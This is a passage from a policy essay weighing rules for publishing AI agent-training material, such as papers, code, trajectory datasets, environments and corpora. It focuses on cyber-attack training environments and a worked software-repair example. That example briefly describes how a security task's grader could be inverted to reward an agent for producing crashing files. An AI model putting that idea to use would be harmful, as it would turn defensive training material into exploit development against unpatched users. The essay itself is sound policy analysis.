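A still narrower rule would cover only environments that train listed abilities, such as breaking into computers. The closest real case is again the Chinese draft, which would ban exports of technology for generating malware with AI and restrict tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities. The draft covers such technology in general, not training environments specifically.

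Specialised environments were valuable for training hacking agents at first. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) presents what it calls the first environment designed for training agents on security tasks with running software, and argues that ordinary programming practice transfers poorly to those tasks. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) makes the same argument in support of a training method that doesn't run the software. Judging by Kimi K3.1 Pro, transfer seems to have improved since then, which would make a limit on these environments less effective.

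The limit would also affect people who defend networks. In *NetForge RL* (Jankowski, 2026), one agent attacks a simulated company network while three others defend it, so the defending agents can't train without an attacker. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) collects advice from academia, industry and government on training agents to protect networks, including those of critical infrastructure. A ban would stop such groups from sharing their environments. Vetted access through a national cybersecurity agency would be better, because the agency could admit defenders and would know which attack skills were already common.

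### Which rule suits which material

| Material | Contribution to outside agent-building | Ease of copying | Cost to research of restricting it | Feasible rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method papers | Usually moderate | Very easy | Very high | Voluntary delay for exceptional results |
| Code | Moderate, but high for less skilled teams | Very easy | High | None for general training code |
| Trace datasets | High for large agent sets, low for small reasoning sets | Very easy | Moderate | Removal of dangerous subjects |
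| Environments | High and long-lasting | Easy, unless a host keeps the files | High for ordinary tasks, moderate for attack tasks | Vetted access for listed abilities |
| Pretraining corpora | Low now, high if good base models become scarce | Slow but possible | Very high | Removal of rare, dangerous knowledge |

Most method papers resemble ones already published, so they add only moderately to what outsiders can do, but an exceptional one, such as *DeepSeek-R1*, can help many groups at once. A compulsory rule on publishing methods would often fail to contain them, because ideas spread easily, and it would hold back researchers everywhere, who depend on one another's methods. It would also be the hardest kind of rule to defend in an American court. A voluntary delay would at least give regulators time to test an exceptional method.

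Published code most helps people who couldn't write it from the paper, and anyone can copy a repository in minutes. But restricting code would make errors in published results much harder to catch, and people use the same training libraries to build chatbots as to build agents. No rule for general training code seems useful enough to justify these drawbacks.

Large sets of agent trajectories deserve more attention than small sets of reasoning traces, because they contributed most to Klear's software training, while the small sets are cheap to recreate. Both are easy to copy. Well-funded researchers could generate their own if they lost access, but small groups often couldn't, so restricting access would do moderate harm. Publishers can search the text for dangerous subjects and remove them before release, but vetting users would fail as soon as one approved user shared a copy.

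Environments stay useful longer than trajectories, and people can easily copy them unless a host runs them on its own servers. Restricting ordinary programming environments would hinder a great deal of harmless research. Fewer people need attack environments, and most defenders could continue their work under a vetting system, with some delay.

A pretraining corpus is of little use to someone who already has a good base model, but it would become essential if developers stopped releasing weights. Its size slows copying but doesn't prevent it. Restricting whole corpora would end most independent experiments on pretraining, but removing a small share of the documents, as in *Deep Ignorance*, leaves the rest usable.

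### Can a narrow rule separate tools from agents?

Supporters of a general ban can object that agent training is too general for narrower rules to work. Practice at one kind of long task makes a model better at others, so exempting harmless subjects would exempt most of what an agent builder needs.

Good evidence supports the objection. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research. None involved software engineering, yet the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 5.8 points. It also ran a formal test in nearly twice as many of its attempts as before. The team thinks the long tasks taught the model to keep track of its goals and check its work, though the experiment didn't isolate the cause. A rule that exempted office software as a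 harmless application would have allowed this training.

Publication rules can't separate tools from agents, because training a model to check its work makes a tool more reliable as well as making an agent more capable. A tool-only regime would have to draw its line at the point where somebody connects a model to a scaffold and lets it act. Narrow publication rules can still limit how good outsiders' agents become at particular dangerous jobs, as long as skills learned from other training don't fully carry over. Training on the office tasks added 5.8 points in software engineering, while training directly on software trajectories added about 30 to Klear's small model. The models and tests differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that training on the subject itself still matters.

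This reply is fairly convincing for biological weapons, which depend on specialised data, but much less so for hacking, given Kimi K3.1 Pro's 81%. It also leaves a tool-only regime with a serious problem, because licensing and liability can control how companies connect models to scaffolds, but an outsider can write a basic scaffold and run it in private.

### An environment for fixing software bugs

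Suppose a university wants to publish 5,000 software repair tasks, 250 of which involve security flaws. In one of the 250, a damaged image file makes a picture viewer write outside the memory reserved for it. The hidden test opens the file and checks that the viewer rejects it safely. The agent earns a reward if it repairs the viewer without breaking anything else.

The task trains defence, but an attacker could use it in two ways. The damaged file still works against anyone who hasn't updated the viewer. A user could also reverse the grading program, so that the agent earns its reward by creating a file that crashes the unrepaired version. This would mean changing only a few lines of the grader and nothing in the container. A rule based on what an environment rewards would allow the original task, but one that also considered what somebody could turn it into would cover almost any program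 with a known bug.

Vetted access would do little here, because each flaw and its repair are usually visible in the project's public history. Removing all 250 security tasks would deprive defenders of useful practice, and an agent could still learn to read and debug unfamiliar code from the other 4,750. A short delay would be better, and the university could publish the 4,750 at once and hold each security task until most users had installed the repair. The maintainers of the affected programs could decide when to release each task, since they know how serious the flaw is and how quickly their users update.

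Under a tool-only regime, the 4,750 ordinary tasks would be the greater concern, because they train an agent to work through long jobs by itself. But a company building a permitted assistant, which only suggests repairs for a programmer to approve, would want the same tasks. Withholding them would also achieve little while much larger collections remain public.
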